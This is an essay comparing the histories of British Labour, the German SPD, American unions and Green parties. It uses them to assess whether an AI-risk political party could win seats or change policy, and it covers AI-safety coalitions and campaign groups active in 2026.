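The deal caused resentment on both sides. Purdue's *George Lansbury and the Middlesbrough Election of 1906* describes local socialists who disliked the links with Liberalism and pressed for more independence. According to Iles's *Organiser par excellence* (2006), the historian Roy Douglas blamed Gladstone for giving Labour its first opportunity to grow. In 2025 Prospect used the same history to warn the Conservatives against a pact with Reform UK. Large parties now know how the Liberals' deal ended, and an AI party would have to make one of them lose seats before it could expect a similar offer.

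The table combines Hudson's count of Lib-Labs with Labour's votes and seats from the History Learning Site.

| Election | Lib-Lab MPs | Labour votes | Labour MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 2 | – | – |
| 1885 | 11 | – | – |
| 1900 | 8 | 62,698 | 2 |
| 1906 | 23 | 321,663 | 29 |
| January 1910 | 6 | 505,657 | 40 |
| 1918 | – | 1,811,739 | 57 |
| 1923 | – | 4,439,780 | 191 |

Much of the rise in Labour seats by 1910 came from the miners' union, which joined in 1908 and brought most of its Lib-Lab MPs with it. Labour's later growth also owed a great deal to luck. The Liberals split during the First World War, and a 1918 law roughly tripled the electorate. Labour became the largest opposition party that year with only 57 seats, as UK Parliament's *Red story, yellow story* notes. Its first government had no majority and lasted less than ten months.

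### Whether the unions needed their own party

The Trade Disputes Act of 1906, passed less than seven years after the committee's founding, protected unions from claims like the Taff Vale company's. The Liberals had a majority of 129 and did not need Labour's votes to pass it. According to the TUC, so many Liberal candidates had pledged during the campaign to support the unions' own bill that the new government felt obliged to accept its principles. The 23 Lib-Labs worked with the Labour MPs to pass the Act. ASVA is trying something similar with its voter pledges, but the unions had far more voters behind them.

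Together with the repeal of 1875, this suggests that a large, organised group of voters could change the law without a party. But the Conservatives had let the Taff Vale ruling stand for more than four years, and Liberal candidates made their promises after Labour had shown in by-elections that it could take seats. Competition from Labour may have led the Liberals to promise more. The evidence is not enough to separate the effect of that competition from the ordinary influence of union members' votes.

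Later events give better evidence that the party's seats mattered. In 1909 the House of Lords ruled in the Osborne case that unions could not spend their funds on politics, which cut off the money for Labour MPs' salaries. The Liberals had promised in 1891 to pay MPs, but their leaders were lukewarm about it. After the elections of 1910 the Liberals had no majority and relied on Labour and Irish votes. They introduced a salary for MPs in 1911, and a 1913 law let unions set up political funds again. But both measures did more to help the unions stay in politics than to improve working conditions.

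Historians disagree about how the Liberals would have fared without a rival. Hudson thinks history might well have been different if the Liberals had run around 50 working-class candidates by the mid-1890s. Henry Pelling thought long-term changes were dividing British voters by class and would have weakened the Liberals anyway. Peter Clarke, who studied Lancashire, argued that the Liberals were still winning workers' votes through social reform before the First World War. The argument was still going in 2007, when the Journal of Liberal History printed a debate between a pessimist and an optimist about the party's prospects in 1906.

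Clarke's account fits the old-age pensions of 1908, which the Liberals introduced while they still had a majority. They would probably have reversed Taff Vale too, since so many of their own voters belonged to unions. Local Liberals seem less likely to have given up many safe seats. The Labour Representation Committee complained in 1902 that party leaders' goodwill was "quite ineffective", because local politicians gave labour candidates only the seats that rich men didn't want.

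So the unions needed a party more to win seats than to pass laws. Most AI-risk campaigners want a particular policy and do not care whether the people who pass it come from their own ranks, so the Trade Disputes Act is a closer model for them than the Labour government of 1924.

### Germany's party under repression

German workers could not rely on large unions or a friendly Liberal party. Two socialist groups merged in 1875 to form what became the Social Democratic Party (SPD). In 1878 Chancellor Otto von Bismarck got parliament to ban socialist associations, meetings and newspapers. Socialists could still stand for parliament as individuals, and almost all men over 25 could vote.

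The party's vote fell from about 493,000 in 1877 to 312,000 in 1881, then grew to 1.4 million, nearly a fifth of the total, in 1890, the year the ban lapsed. By 1912 the SPD had more than 4 million votes and 110 of the 397 seats. It first led a government in November 1918, 43 years after the merger, following military defeat and revolution.

Unlike Labour, the SPD grew large before the unions did. The socialist unions had about 300,000 members in 1890 and 2.5 million by 1913, and party activists helped build many of them. A party can therefore create its own organised base, but this took the SPD decades. Singing clubs, sports clubs and welfare funds kept supporters together while political meetings were illegal, and the ban gave them a common grievance.

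The voting system also helped the SPD. If nobody won more than half the vote in a district, the top two candidates went to a run-off. Workers could support the SPD in the first round without letting the party furthest from their own views win, so the SPD had less need for a pact like Labour's.

Bismarck also tried to win workers away from the socialists by introducing sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and old-age pensions in 1889. The socialist vote kept growing, but workers still got the benefits. An AI party might also get a useful law from a government hostile to it.

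### Why American unions formed no lasting party

American unions had members and money and faced hostile judges, yet they mostly worked through the existing parties. Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor, told unions to reward their friends and punish their enemies in either party. The AI campaign funds now take the same approach.

The American counterpart to Taff Vale came in 1908, when the Supreme Court let a hat manufacturer sue union members under antitrust law over a boycott. Gompers responded by supporting the Democratic candidate for president, who lost. Congress passed a law in 1914 to protect unions, but judges interpreted it narrowly. British unions had waited five years after Taff Vale for legal protection, while American unions did not get effective limits on court orders against strikes until 1932 or a strong national right to bargain until 1935.

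That comparison supports having a party, but British judges could not strike down an act of Parliament. American unions would have faced a Supreme Court with that power over legislation even if they had formed their own party. They eventually got strong protection through the Democrats.

Other Americans tried to build workers' parties. The Socialist Eugene Debs won 6% of the presidential vote in 1912, but his party elected only two members of the US House. The Farmer-Labor Party won the governorship of Minnesota in 1930 and merged with the state's Democrats in 1944.

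Scholars have offered many explanations for why the United States has no major labour party. One is plurality voting, and the presidency adds to the difficulty because a party has to win a national contest to control the executive. But Britain and Canada also use plurality voting and have labour parties. Selig Perlman pointed out that white American men could vote before large-scale industry arrived, so workers did not have to fight for the vote as a class. Werner Sombart stressed American workers' higher living standards. Race, religion and language also divided workers, and many unions excluded black people.

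Comparisons with similar countries help to judge between these explanations. Robin Archer compared the United States with Australia, where workers also had early voting rights and high wages but formed a labour party in the 1890s. He therefore gave more weight to the violent repression of American strikes, and to union leaders' fear that religious and socialist quarrels would split their organisations. Barry Eidlin compared the United States with Canada during the Depression, when Franklin Roosevelt brought workers into the Democratic coalition while Canada's main parties rebuffed them and left room for a new party.

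Eidlin's explanation is the most relevant to AI risk because it depends on what the large parties do. Democrats have begun to take up AI risk through the bill to ban superintelligence and the 2026 campaigns. If they continue, an American AI party may find that its natural supporters already back the Democrats, as the socialists found in the 1930s.

### Who could do for AI risk what the unions did for Labour

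The AI risk movement's resources are almost the opposite of early Labour's. The Labour Representation Committee had nearly 376,000 affiliated members and £243 in its first year. Public First Action has raised $80 million but has no comparable membership. It can buy advertising with that money, but this does not give it local branches or people who will talk to their colleagues for years.

The closest parallel to Labour's founding conference in AI politics is a meeting held in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. About 90 church leaders, union representatives, progressives and Trump supporters attended without knowing who else was coming, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). In March the Future of Life Institute, which helped to organise the effort, published the resulting statement of 33 principles (Hardin,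 *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, 2026).

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. It also calls for off-switches, protections for children and legal liability for AI companies. Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

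The list of supporters shows a wide range of opinion but little organised strength. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed, but the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, is not on the list. The president of the National Association of Evangelicals signed as an individual. Many other entries are small businesses, including a photographer and a travel website, and several organisations appear twice.

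Signing also commits an organisation to very little. The Project Liberty Institute added that some of the liability provisions needed more work. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training and then founded xAI (TAG24, *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*). The teachers' union can sign the declaration and still endorse a candidate who rejects it.

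Each union in the Labour Representation Committee had to pay annual dues, and got one conference vote for every thousand members it paid for. The leaders therefore knew roughly how much support they had and what they could spend. But the dues did not show that each member supported the Committee, because unions signed up their members in bulk, and many of those members went on voting Liberal. In 1912, after the miners' union had switched to Labour, the party lost a by-election in Hanley, a seat that a miners' leader had held. Walter Osborne, who brought the court case against unions' political funds, was a branch secretary of the railway union.

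Bulk membership could still help the AI risk movement, because a union could contribute without first convincing every member about superintelligence. The American Federation of Teachers has about 1.8 million members. Labour's penny was very roughly one 18,000th of a working man's yearly earnings, and the same share of a $60,000 salary is a little over $3. If every member paid that, the union would raise about $6 million a year, less than the $8 million the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on one advertising campaign. The union's members and local branches would help the movement more than the money would.

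Unions also have a concrete grievance, since AI threatens their members' jobs and lets studios copy actors' faces and voices. But an employer could settle those complaints in a contract without making advanced AI any safer. American law bars unions from giving dues money to federal candidates or national parties, although they may pay for independent campaigning. Most American unions are long-standing allies of the Democrats, and the American record suggests that they would press that party to act before helping to found another.

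American churches meet every week, raise their own money and have members in both parties. They could do much to make AI risk familiar to people who distrust technology companies and politicians. However, the ban on campaigning by charities also covers churches, so they could not finance a party as the British unions did.

Opponents of data centres have the most tangible grievance and, like the unions after Taff Vale, know whom to blame. But a local group could fade once a developer leaves, as the Labour Representation League did after the 1875 repeal.

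AI workers are too few to swing many elections, but they have influence because their employers would struggle to replace them. OpenAI staff showed this when their protest led Greg Brockman to drop his gift to Leading the Future. Some AI workers also take part in public campaigns. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that engineers from AI companies came to a New York meeting of the group Humans First. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* includes an interview, at a protest against OpenAI's military contract, with an organiser who had worked in technology. But unlike Labour's miners and railwaymen, many AI workers own shares in the companies they would be trying to restrain.

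New grassroots groups have struggled to keep different kinds of supporters together. Humans First presented its New York meeting in March 2026 as an alliance across party lines. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that a month later it had become an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" campaigning for an "America First AI policy". UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that some activists formed Stop AI because Pause AI does not allow civil disobedience, and that one of them later left after internal disputes. Labour had similar quarrels. The Social Democratic Federation, with 9,000 members, left in 1901, but the unions were so much larger that the committee kept growing.

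Humans in Control, founded in January 2026, is trying to build a membership from nothing. It wants AI safeguards to be a serious issue in 2028, and its staff train volunteers to recruit and lead their own teams, particularly in states that vote early in the presidential primaries. Jon Warnow, its director since August, co-founded the climate group 350.org. The organisation says it is too early to know whether volunteers will stay and run their teams without close help from staff.

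## What the Green parties show about small parties and policy

The first Green parties grew out of local protests, student politics and opposition to nuclear power, and had no unions to pay for their candidates. This makes them a closer match than early Labour for a movement that has to recruit its volunteers one by one. The German Greens entered national government in 1998, twenty-six years after the first Green campaigns. Researchers now have enough elections to test whether a small party of this kind changes what its rivals do and whether it changes the law.

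### From Tasmania to the German cabinet

In March 1972 campaigners trying to save Lake Pedder in Tasmania from a hydroelectric scheme formed the United Tasmania Group, which most histories describe as the first Green party. It won no seats, and the scheme's reservoir flooded the lake. New Zealand's Values Party formed two months later and was the first Green party to contest a national election. It won 2% of the vote that November and about 5% in 1975, but no seats, because New Zealand then used plurality voting. In Britain, a party called People formed in 1973 and later became the Green Party.

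The German Greens had more favourable election rules. They ran a joint list in the 1979 European election, before formally founding a party, and won 3.2% of the vote. That was too little for a seat, but German law repaid campaign costs according to votes, and the list received more than 4 million marks. An American party with the same share would get no public money. The Greens founded their party in 1980, won 1.5% in that year's federal election, and passed the 5% threshold in 1983 with 5.6% and 27 seats. In 1998 they entered the national government as junior partner to the Social Democrats (SPD), with three ministers. Greens in Finland and Italy had joined national governments shortly before.

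Most of these parties had a broad programme from the beginning. The Values Party's first manifesto covered population, women's rights and the law on homosexuality as well as economic growth. The German party declared itself ecological, social, grassroots-democratic and non-violent in its first programme, and it reached parliament at the height of the protests against new NATO missiles. Sweden's Greens, who organised in 1981 after losing a referendum on nuclear power, also wanted lower defence spending and more local self-rule. The British party was slower to broaden. David Toke writes in The Political Quarterly that many people took its cause for a single-issue fad in 1989, and that it only later became a radical movement for social justice as well.

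The German Greens lost some of their founders because the party's members had such different politics. Herbert Gruhl, a former Christian Democrat MP, had hoped to combine ecology with conservative politics. He and other right-leaning members left in 1982 to form a rival party, according to Arend, Ellger and Valentim (2025) in *Green Party Entry and Conservative Backlash*. An AI party that included admirers of both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders would probably split in a similar way once it had to write a tax policy.

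Even so, *Fertile soil* (Grant and Tilley, 2018) cites research suggesting that the German Greens gained support as they moved from radical environmentalism to a wider programme that included feminism and multiculturalism. The party also became more moderate and more professional at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new issues. After its first electoral success, a small party has to attract new voters with other issues while keeping those who supported it for its original one.

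The German election of 1990 shows what can happen to a party whose main issue drops out of the news. While every other party campaigned on reunification, the West German Greens put up posters saying that everyone was talking about Germany, but they were talking about the weather. They won 4.8% in the west and lost all their seats there. They were right that climate change was important, but this did not make voters care about it that year.

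### How large parties can shrink or strengthen a small one

Before 2000, Germany's Greens won as much as 8.3% of the vote, while Denmark's never won more than 1.4%, although the two countries were equally environmentally minded (Meguid 2009, *An Analysis of Niche Party Fortunes in Western Europe*). Voting rules cannot explain the difference, because both countries use proportional representation and Denmark's threshold is only 2%. Bonnie Meguid, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, looks for the explanation in how the large parties behaved.

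Older theories assume that people vote for the party whose position is closest to their own. If so, only parties with similar positions threaten a small party, because they can take its voters by moving closer to it. *Competition Between Unequals* (Meguid 2005) argues that large parties also influence how much an issue matters to voters and whom they trust to handle it. A large party can therefore raise or lower the Green vote even if it has no hope of winning Green voters itself.

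Suppose a Green party demands the closure of nuclear plants. If a large party dismisses the demand by saying nothing, voters hear less about nuclear power and are more likely to vote on taxes or jobs. If it accommodates the Greens by promising closures itself, nuclear power becomes more prominent, but people who want closures can now vote for a party that might govern. If it loudly opposes closures, it makes the issue more prominent and confirms the Greens as the party for voters who want closures.

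| Large party's response | Salience of the issue | Issue ownership | Expected effect on the small party's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | Falls | Stays where it was | Falls |
| Accommodate | Rises | Moves towards the large party | Falls |
| Oppose | Rises | Small party's hold strengthens | Rises |

There are usually two large parties, and they may want different results. A conservative party can gain by attacking the Greens, because the attacks bring the Greens extra votes, mostly from the Social Democrats. The Social Democrats then have to accommodate the Greens strongly enough to outweigh the effect of the attacks.

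Meguid tested the theory on votes for Green and radical right parties in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000. She inferred the large parties' strategies mainly from their manifestos. She classed a party as dismissive if it gave the issue less than 5% of its manifesto, or if its statements for and against were so evenly balanced that its position was unclear. Otherwise, she classed it as accommodating if more than 60% of its statements favoured the small party's side, and as opposing if fewer than 40% did. When both large parties opposed the small one, its vote was about six percentage points higher. Dismissal and accommodation were associated with substantial losses for the small party.

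But the six-point figure is weak evidence about Greens. Grant and Tilley note that the two main parties never both opposed the Greens in any election Meguid studied, so the estimate must come from radical-right parties. Grant and Tilley repeated the test for Greens alone, using 347 elections in 32 countries between 1970 and 2015, and at first found no sign that accommodation hurt them.

Grant and Tilley found that the effect depends on the Green party's age. They estimate that when a large party moves toward the Greens' position on the environment, the Green vote changes by −1.38 + 0.44 × the number of elections the Greens have contested, in percentage points. A Green party in its first election loses 0.94 points, about a quarter of the average Green vote of 3.8%. By its fourth election it gains 0.38 points, and by its eighth it gains 2.14. Grant and Tilley suggest that a large party can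 take over the issue while the Greens are still new, but once voters firmly associate the environment with the Greens, every promise by a rival reminds voters of the Greens.

These are correlations. Large parties tend to discuss the environment when the public is already worried about it, and that worry may raise the Green vote by itself. The estimate of early losses is also fairly uncertain. But if it is roughly right, the response Kuperman wants from the larger parties would reduce a new AI party's vote.

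### Britain after 1989

The British Greens' best result seemed to produce that outcome. In the European election of June 1989 they won 14.9% of the vote and came third. *Stealing the Environmental Title* (Meguid 2008) reports that their candidates beat Labour's in six constituencies. Pollsters found that the environment had overtaken unemployment as the problem the public considered most important. The Greens won no seats, because Britain still elected its members of the European Parliament by plurality voting.

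The larger parties took notice, and in 1990 the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats each published a white paper, or policy statement, on the environment, according to IES, a professional body for environmental scientists. Labour eventually took over the issue and the Green vote declined, according to *Why New Political Parties Sizzle or Fizzle* (2008), a university press release about Meguid's research. The Greens won 0.5% of the vote in the 1992 general election and about 3% in the 1994 European election.

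However, the Conservatives had begun to take up the environment before the vote. Margaret Thatcher gave her best-known speech on the subject to the Royal Society in September 1988, nine months before the Greens' success. McKay and Mouhot, in *The Green Breakthrough of 1989*, describe the Conservative white paper as the result of a long campaign led by the Green Alliance, a pressure group. At the seminar whose record they edited, Sara Parkin, the Greens' best-known speaker in 1989, traced Thatcher's interest to a diplomat, Crispin Tickell. He gave Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, a paper on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere to read on a plane. Parkin's account is an unusually good example for supporters of expert advice, especially as she is a former leader of the party that might have claimed the credit.

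Accommodation does not fully explain the decline either. Parkin said the party "imploded" because it was not prepared to succeed. It appointed 32 speakers after the election, quarrelled over whether it should be a political party at all, and left her to get her briefings from environmental groups. Those groups were also losing members and income as Britain went into recession, which suggests that people were losing interest in environmental issues generally. According to *The Greening of British Politics*, low turnout, an unpopular Conservative campaign and the collapse of the centre parties' alliance had inflated the 1989 vote in the first place.

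The voting system would have held the party back in any case. That September, Anderson (1989) reported in *Which Way Is Green?* that the Greens stood at 9% in opinion polls but were unlikely to win a seat in Parliament because their support was so evenly spread. In 1999, when Britain first elected its members of the European Parliament proportionally, the Greens won two seats with about 6% of the vote, less than half the share that had won them no seats in 1989.

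The policy that followed was modest. In 1990 Thatcher's government said Britain would return its carbon dioxide emissions to their 1990 level by 2005, provided other countries did their part. Emissions fell faster than the target required, mostly because newly privatised electricity companies switched from coal to gas. A party can push a rival to make a promise, but the promise's effect may depend on events that have little to do with either party.

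### Whether Greens change their rivals

One study used 521 manifestos that established parties in 16 Western European countries issued between 1980 and 2011 to track how each party's manifesto changed after a niche party had done well. Established parties took tougher positions on immigration and gave it more attention after radical right parties did well. After Green parties did well, they did not significantly change their positions on the environment, and they wrote less about it than before. The drop was largest among parties of the right.

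Issue ownership probably explains the difference. In surveys from six countries, 42% of people who ranked the environment among the two most important problems thought a Green party was the most competent to deal with it. Only 16% of those who ranked immigration that highly thought a radical right party was the most competent on immigration. A conservative party can win votes from its rivals by talking about immigration, but it mostly promotes the Greens if it talks about the environment. This fits Grant and Tilley's finding that older Green parties gain when other parties adopt their issue, which would give large parties a reason to stay quiet about it.

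Other researchers have found the opposite, that large parties take up the environment when Greens threaten them. Comparisons between countries can mislead. Swedes may care more about nature than Spaniards, in which case Sweden will have both stronger Greens and greener Social Democrats even if neither party influences the other. Following the same party over time avoids this problem, but it cannot rule out every other cause, and it measures what parties write, which is not always what they do in office.

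Green success can also strengthen opponents. Arend and colleagues compared German counties from 1969 to 2017 in states where the Greens had just entered the state parliament with counties in states where they had not. At the next federal election, the Christian Democrats' vote rose by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points more in the counties where the Greens had entered. Surveys from 1983 suggest that conservative voters objected to the Greens' behaviour more than to their policies. The new Green members of parliament had brought knitting, flowers and banners into the chamber and ignored the dress code. An AI party could avoid much of this reaction by following parliamentary conventions on dress and conduct.

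### What changes when Greens hold seats

The strongest evidence that Green seats affect policy comes from Swedish local councils. Places with many Green voters would probably have greener policies even if no Green sat on the council. To separate the effect of the seat from the effect of the voters, *Shades of Brown and Green* (Folke, 2014) compares councils where a party only just won a seat with councils where it only just missed one. When a few dozen votes decide the seat, the two groups of councils should be alike in everything except who sits on them.

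Folke (2009), a working paper, counts a result as close if a shift of 0.25% of the vote would have changed a party's seats. Sweden has 290 municipalities and about seven main parties, so there were hundreds of such cases. Folke measured environmental policy with a magazine's yearly scores for each municipality between 1993 and 2001. When the Greens gained one percentage point of the seats from most other parties, the municipality's score rose by about two points out of a hundred.

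In 1994, for example, the Greens won 3.69% of the vote in Forshaga and 3.55% in nearby Årjäng. Both councils had 41 seats, and the Greens got two in Forshaga and one in Årjäng. Over the following years, Forshaga scored 46% and Årjäng 35%. Folke attributes about five points of this 11-point gap to the extra seat.

This is a large effect for one councillor, but the scores measure effort rather than results. A council gained points for recycling schemes, buying green products or running environmental audits, and an information campaign for residents and businesses could add ten points. Nobody measured whether the air or water became cleaner. Swedish councils also suit small parties because governing parties do not have to vote together on everything, so a single Green can find different allies for each proposal. Holding the balance of power between left and right explained only about a third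 of the Greens' effect in Folke's early estimates.

Green parties have not always achieved more by winning higher office. In 2011 the German state of Baden-Württemberg elected the first government led by a Green, partly because the nuclear disaster at Fukushima in Japan happened 16 days before the vote. *Green governments* (Potrafke and Wüthrich, 2020) compares the state with a weighted average of other German states that had followed a similar path until then. It finds no evidence that the new government lowered carbon dioxide emissions or increased the use of renewable energy overall. Wind power's share fell relative to that average, partly because environmentalists disagreed about turbines, which can damage landscapes and wildlife that some Greens want to protect.

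A German state controls only some of the policies that affect its emissions. The European Union puts a price on emissions from power stations and heavy industry, and the federal government sets most renewable subsidies. Baden-Württemberg had also relied on nuclear plants for about half of its electricity, and had to replace some of it after two reactors closed in 2011. But the Greens have led the state government since 2011, and Table.Media's *Baden-Württemberg* (2026) reported in March that emissions were still falling far too slowly for the state to become climate-neutral by 2040, as planned.

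Greens may have more influence on other parties' spending. Clegg and Galindo Gutierrez (2023), in *Green electoral performance and national climate change commitment*, found that governing parties in EU countries spend more on climate measures after the Greens have done well. This is a correlation, and growing public concern could cause both the Green votes and the spending. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the reduced attention to climate in manifestos, unless governing parties prefer to satisfy worried voters through spending while keeping the subject out of their campaigns.

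### The American Greens in 2000

In the 2000 US presidential election, the Green candidate Ralph Nader won 2.7% of the national vote. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes over Al Gore. Nader received 97,488 votes in the state. If all of Nader's Florida voters had chosen Bush or Gore instead, Gore would have needed only 50.3% of them to win.

Gore would probably have got more than that. The political scientists Michael Herron and Jeffrey Lewis examined about three million Florida ballots to see how Nader's supporters had voted in other contests. They estimated that about 60% would have chosen Gore and at least 40% Bush. A 60–40 split would have given Gore a net gain of about 19,500 votes. If half of Nader's voters had stayed at home and the rest had split the same way, the gain would have been nearly 10,000.

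Nader's defenders reply that blaming him singles out one cause among many. Every other minor candidate in Florida also won more than 537 votes, a confusing ballot in Palm Beach County cost Gore thousands, and far more registered Democrats voted for Bush than for Nader. All this is true, and so is the estimate that Gore would have won without Nader. Herron and Lewis themselves stressed that Nader's voters were less reliably Democratic than most people assume, and that they mattered only because the result was so close.

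The University of Rochester's press release goes further and credits a Republican group with tipping the election by paying for advertisements that praised Nader's environmental record. That is doubtful, because according to reports at the time the advertisements ran in Oregon, Washington and Wisconsin, all of which Gore won. The advertisements do confirm that a large party will help a small one when it expects the small one to hurt its main rival.

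The result was bad for the Greens' own cause. Gore had written a book about the climate and helped to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, while Bush rejected the treaty two months after taking office. The Green candidate in 2004 won 0.1% of the vote. Oliver Kuperman's case for an American AI party relies on his belief that the Greens pushed the Democrats towards action on climate, but Gore held his views long before Nader ran. Green competition does seem to affect how the two main parties advertise on the environment in House races, but this doesn't show that it changed their policies.

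A party can also be too weak to bargain but strong enough to do harm. Nader was unlikely to get concessions from Gore, whom many Nader supporters regarded as hardly better than Bush. Unless Nader withdrew as part of a deal, his candidacy could affect the result only by helping Bush.

### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's closure of its nuclear plants is the largest policy a Green party can plausibly claim. In 2000 the government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the electricity companies to limit each plant to about 32 years of operation, which became law in 2002. Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the plants' lives in 2010. Days after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, her government took the oldest reactors offline, and that summer the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short extension during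 the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The Greens were in opposition in 2011, so this is a clear case of accommodation by a large party. It is harder to judge how much the Greens contributed to it. The SPD had turned against nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and the Fukushima accident changed Merkel's mind. But several other countries kept their nuclear plants open after Fukushima. Germany had a party that had demanded closure for 30 years, an existing law to return to, and a state election two weeks away in Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party lost despite her reversal.

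The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of the exit. They used hourly data from power plants to predict how much electricity each would have produced if Germany had not closed reactors after Fukushima. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, they put the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year caused by air pollution. The version published in 2022 gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They concluded that the reduction in accident risk and nuclear waste was worth far less than this.

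The total depends heavily on the value placed on each death, which the 2019 figures imply is nearly $8 million. If that value were halved, perhaps because air pollution mostly kills old people, the yearly cost would drop from $12 billion to about $8 billion, which is still large.

Defenders of the exit have a more serious reply, which is that renewables might have grown less without it. Between 2010 and 2020, Germany's nuclear output fell by more than half, but its electricity from coal also fell by about half, and its electricity from renewables more than doubled. The coalition that agreed to close the reactors also passed the subsidies that started the growth of renewables, which might have had less political support without the promise of closure. Jarvis and his colleagues compare the real Germany with one that had the same wind and solar farms but more reactors. If keeping the reactors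 open had led to fewer wind farms, the benefit of keeping them would have been smaller.

This reply weakens the estimate but does not refute it. Once the wind and solar farms existed, each year of nuclear power would have allowed coal plants to run less, and the government could have closed coal first. Greens had strong reasons not to propose closing coal first. Many had joined the party to fight nuclear power, and for most of the party's history they had regarded climate change as one danger among several.

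This case should make people worried about AI uncomfortable. Like them, the anti-nuclear movement wanted to prevent a rare catastrophe whose probability nobody could measure well. It succeeded, and the policy probably caused hundreds of deaths a year from an ordinary, much less noticed danger. A ban on advanced AI could do similar harm if it delayed medical research. That harm might be justified, because human extinction would be far worse than a reactor accident.

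### Which conditions carry over to AI risk

Nuclear power gave the Greens a danger that people could see near their homes. Grant and Tilley found that Green parties do better in countries that get more of their electricity from nuclear plants, and they cite German research showing higher Green votes close to the plants. Data centres are the nearest equivalent in AI, but moving one protects nobody from superintelligence, whereas a town is safer from a nuclear accident if the reactor is moved away.

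The Greens could also start in local government, where a councillor in Forshaga, for example, could improve the town's recycling. Grant and Tilley found that Green parties do better where regions have more power, probably because small parties can win regional seats and show that they can govern. A British AI party would have its best chance in Scotland or Wales, whose parliaments use proportional systems. Yet those parliaments have little authority over AI companies, and no local council can limit how a company in California trains its models.

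Proportional representation affected the Greens' seats more than their votes. In Grant and Tilley's data, the voting system made almost no difference to the Greens' share of the vote, which suggests that many people vote Green to express a view even when the party cannot win. An AI party might therefore attract a respectable vote in Britain or the United States. But it could still win no seats, as happened to the Values Party in New Zealand and the British Greens in 1989. It could also draw enough votes from the major party closer to its views to help the other one win, as the Greens did in Florida in 2000.

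Economic trouble might help an AI party, although it hurt the Greens. Grant and Tilley associate a large rise in unemployment with a fall of about two points in the Green vote, because voters who fear for their jobs treat the environment as a luxury. If voters blamed AI for the lost jobs, they could turn to a party that wanted to restrain AI, though they might be content with protection at work.

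The Greens' experience with large parties is probably the part of their history that applies best to AI risk. Voters don't yet associate AI risk with one party as they associate the environment with the Greens, so a large party could adopt the issue, as some Democrats have begun to do, without drawing attention to a rival. A new AI party's position would be easiest to copy during its first three elections. With elections every four years, those would span about eight years, far longer than the three years in Paul Christiano's forecast.

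## Whether party conflict helps or harms a cause

When one large party adopts a cause, the other may turn against it. American environmentalism is the example that worries AI campaigners most. In 1990 more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next twenty years Democratic support barely changed, while Republican support fell steeply. Jeffrey Heninger examined the split in *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, a 2024 report for AI Impacts, which studies the likely course and effects of advanced AI. The report concludes that party conflict won environmentalists no extra support and took away much of their power to pass laws.

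### What Heninger measured

His longest series of polls comes from the General Social Survey, which in most years from 1974 to 2012 asked Americans whether the country spent too little on the environment. In the late 1970s Democrats were about ten percentage points more likely than Republicans to say so. Support rose in both parties during the 1980s, faster among Republicans, and the gap closed by the end of the decade but then reopened. In Gallup's polls, the gap between the parties over whether global warming would seriously threaten their way of life grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021. Overall concern stayed roughly flat after 2001 because Democrats' growing alarm offset Republicans' growing doubt.

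Heninger counted major environmental laws by presidential term and found that Congress passed far more of them from the 1960s to the 1980s than before or since. He started with two official lists, a 2013 summary of the statutes that the Environmental Protection Agency administers and a Library of Congress guide to environmental law. Those lists alone would undercount recent legislation because Congress now mostly amends old statutes. He therefore added each law's major amendments and predecessors from Wikipedia.

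The count is rough because it gives a modest amendment the same weight as the Clean Air Act and depends on what Wikipedia's editors considered major. Congress also had less left to do once it had passed laws on air, water, waste, toxic substances and endangered species. The count covers only environmental laws, so it cannot show whether Congress also passed fewer laws on other subjects.

Treaties follow the same pattern. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1992 it approved the United Nations climate convention without recording individual votes. But it never ratified four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001, among them the Kyoto Protocol. Climate policy then depended on who was president. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. A later government can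 make up for some of the emissions from a four-year lapse in climate policy, but a ban on superintelligence might fail for good if it lapsed once.

### The alliances Heninger blames

Heninger argues that a party devoted to small government need not oppose environmental rules. Ronald Reagan's Republicans wanted small government, yet Reagan backed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Heninger attributes the party's later opposition to the choices of particular people. According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his argument, climate scientists and environmentalists sought Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive, and fossil-fuel companies then won the Republicans over.

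As a congressman, Al Gore led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research, and in 1992 he became Bill Clinton's running mate. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax that covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon, as well as coal and oil. Industries lobbied for exemptions, and the plan shrank to a small fuel tax. In 1994, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, they used the plan against Democrats.

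Fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to fight limits on emissions. Heninger thinks environmentalists still had time to respond. Until about 1996, most conservative think tanks had no public position on climate change, and one institute produced most of the sceptical papers.

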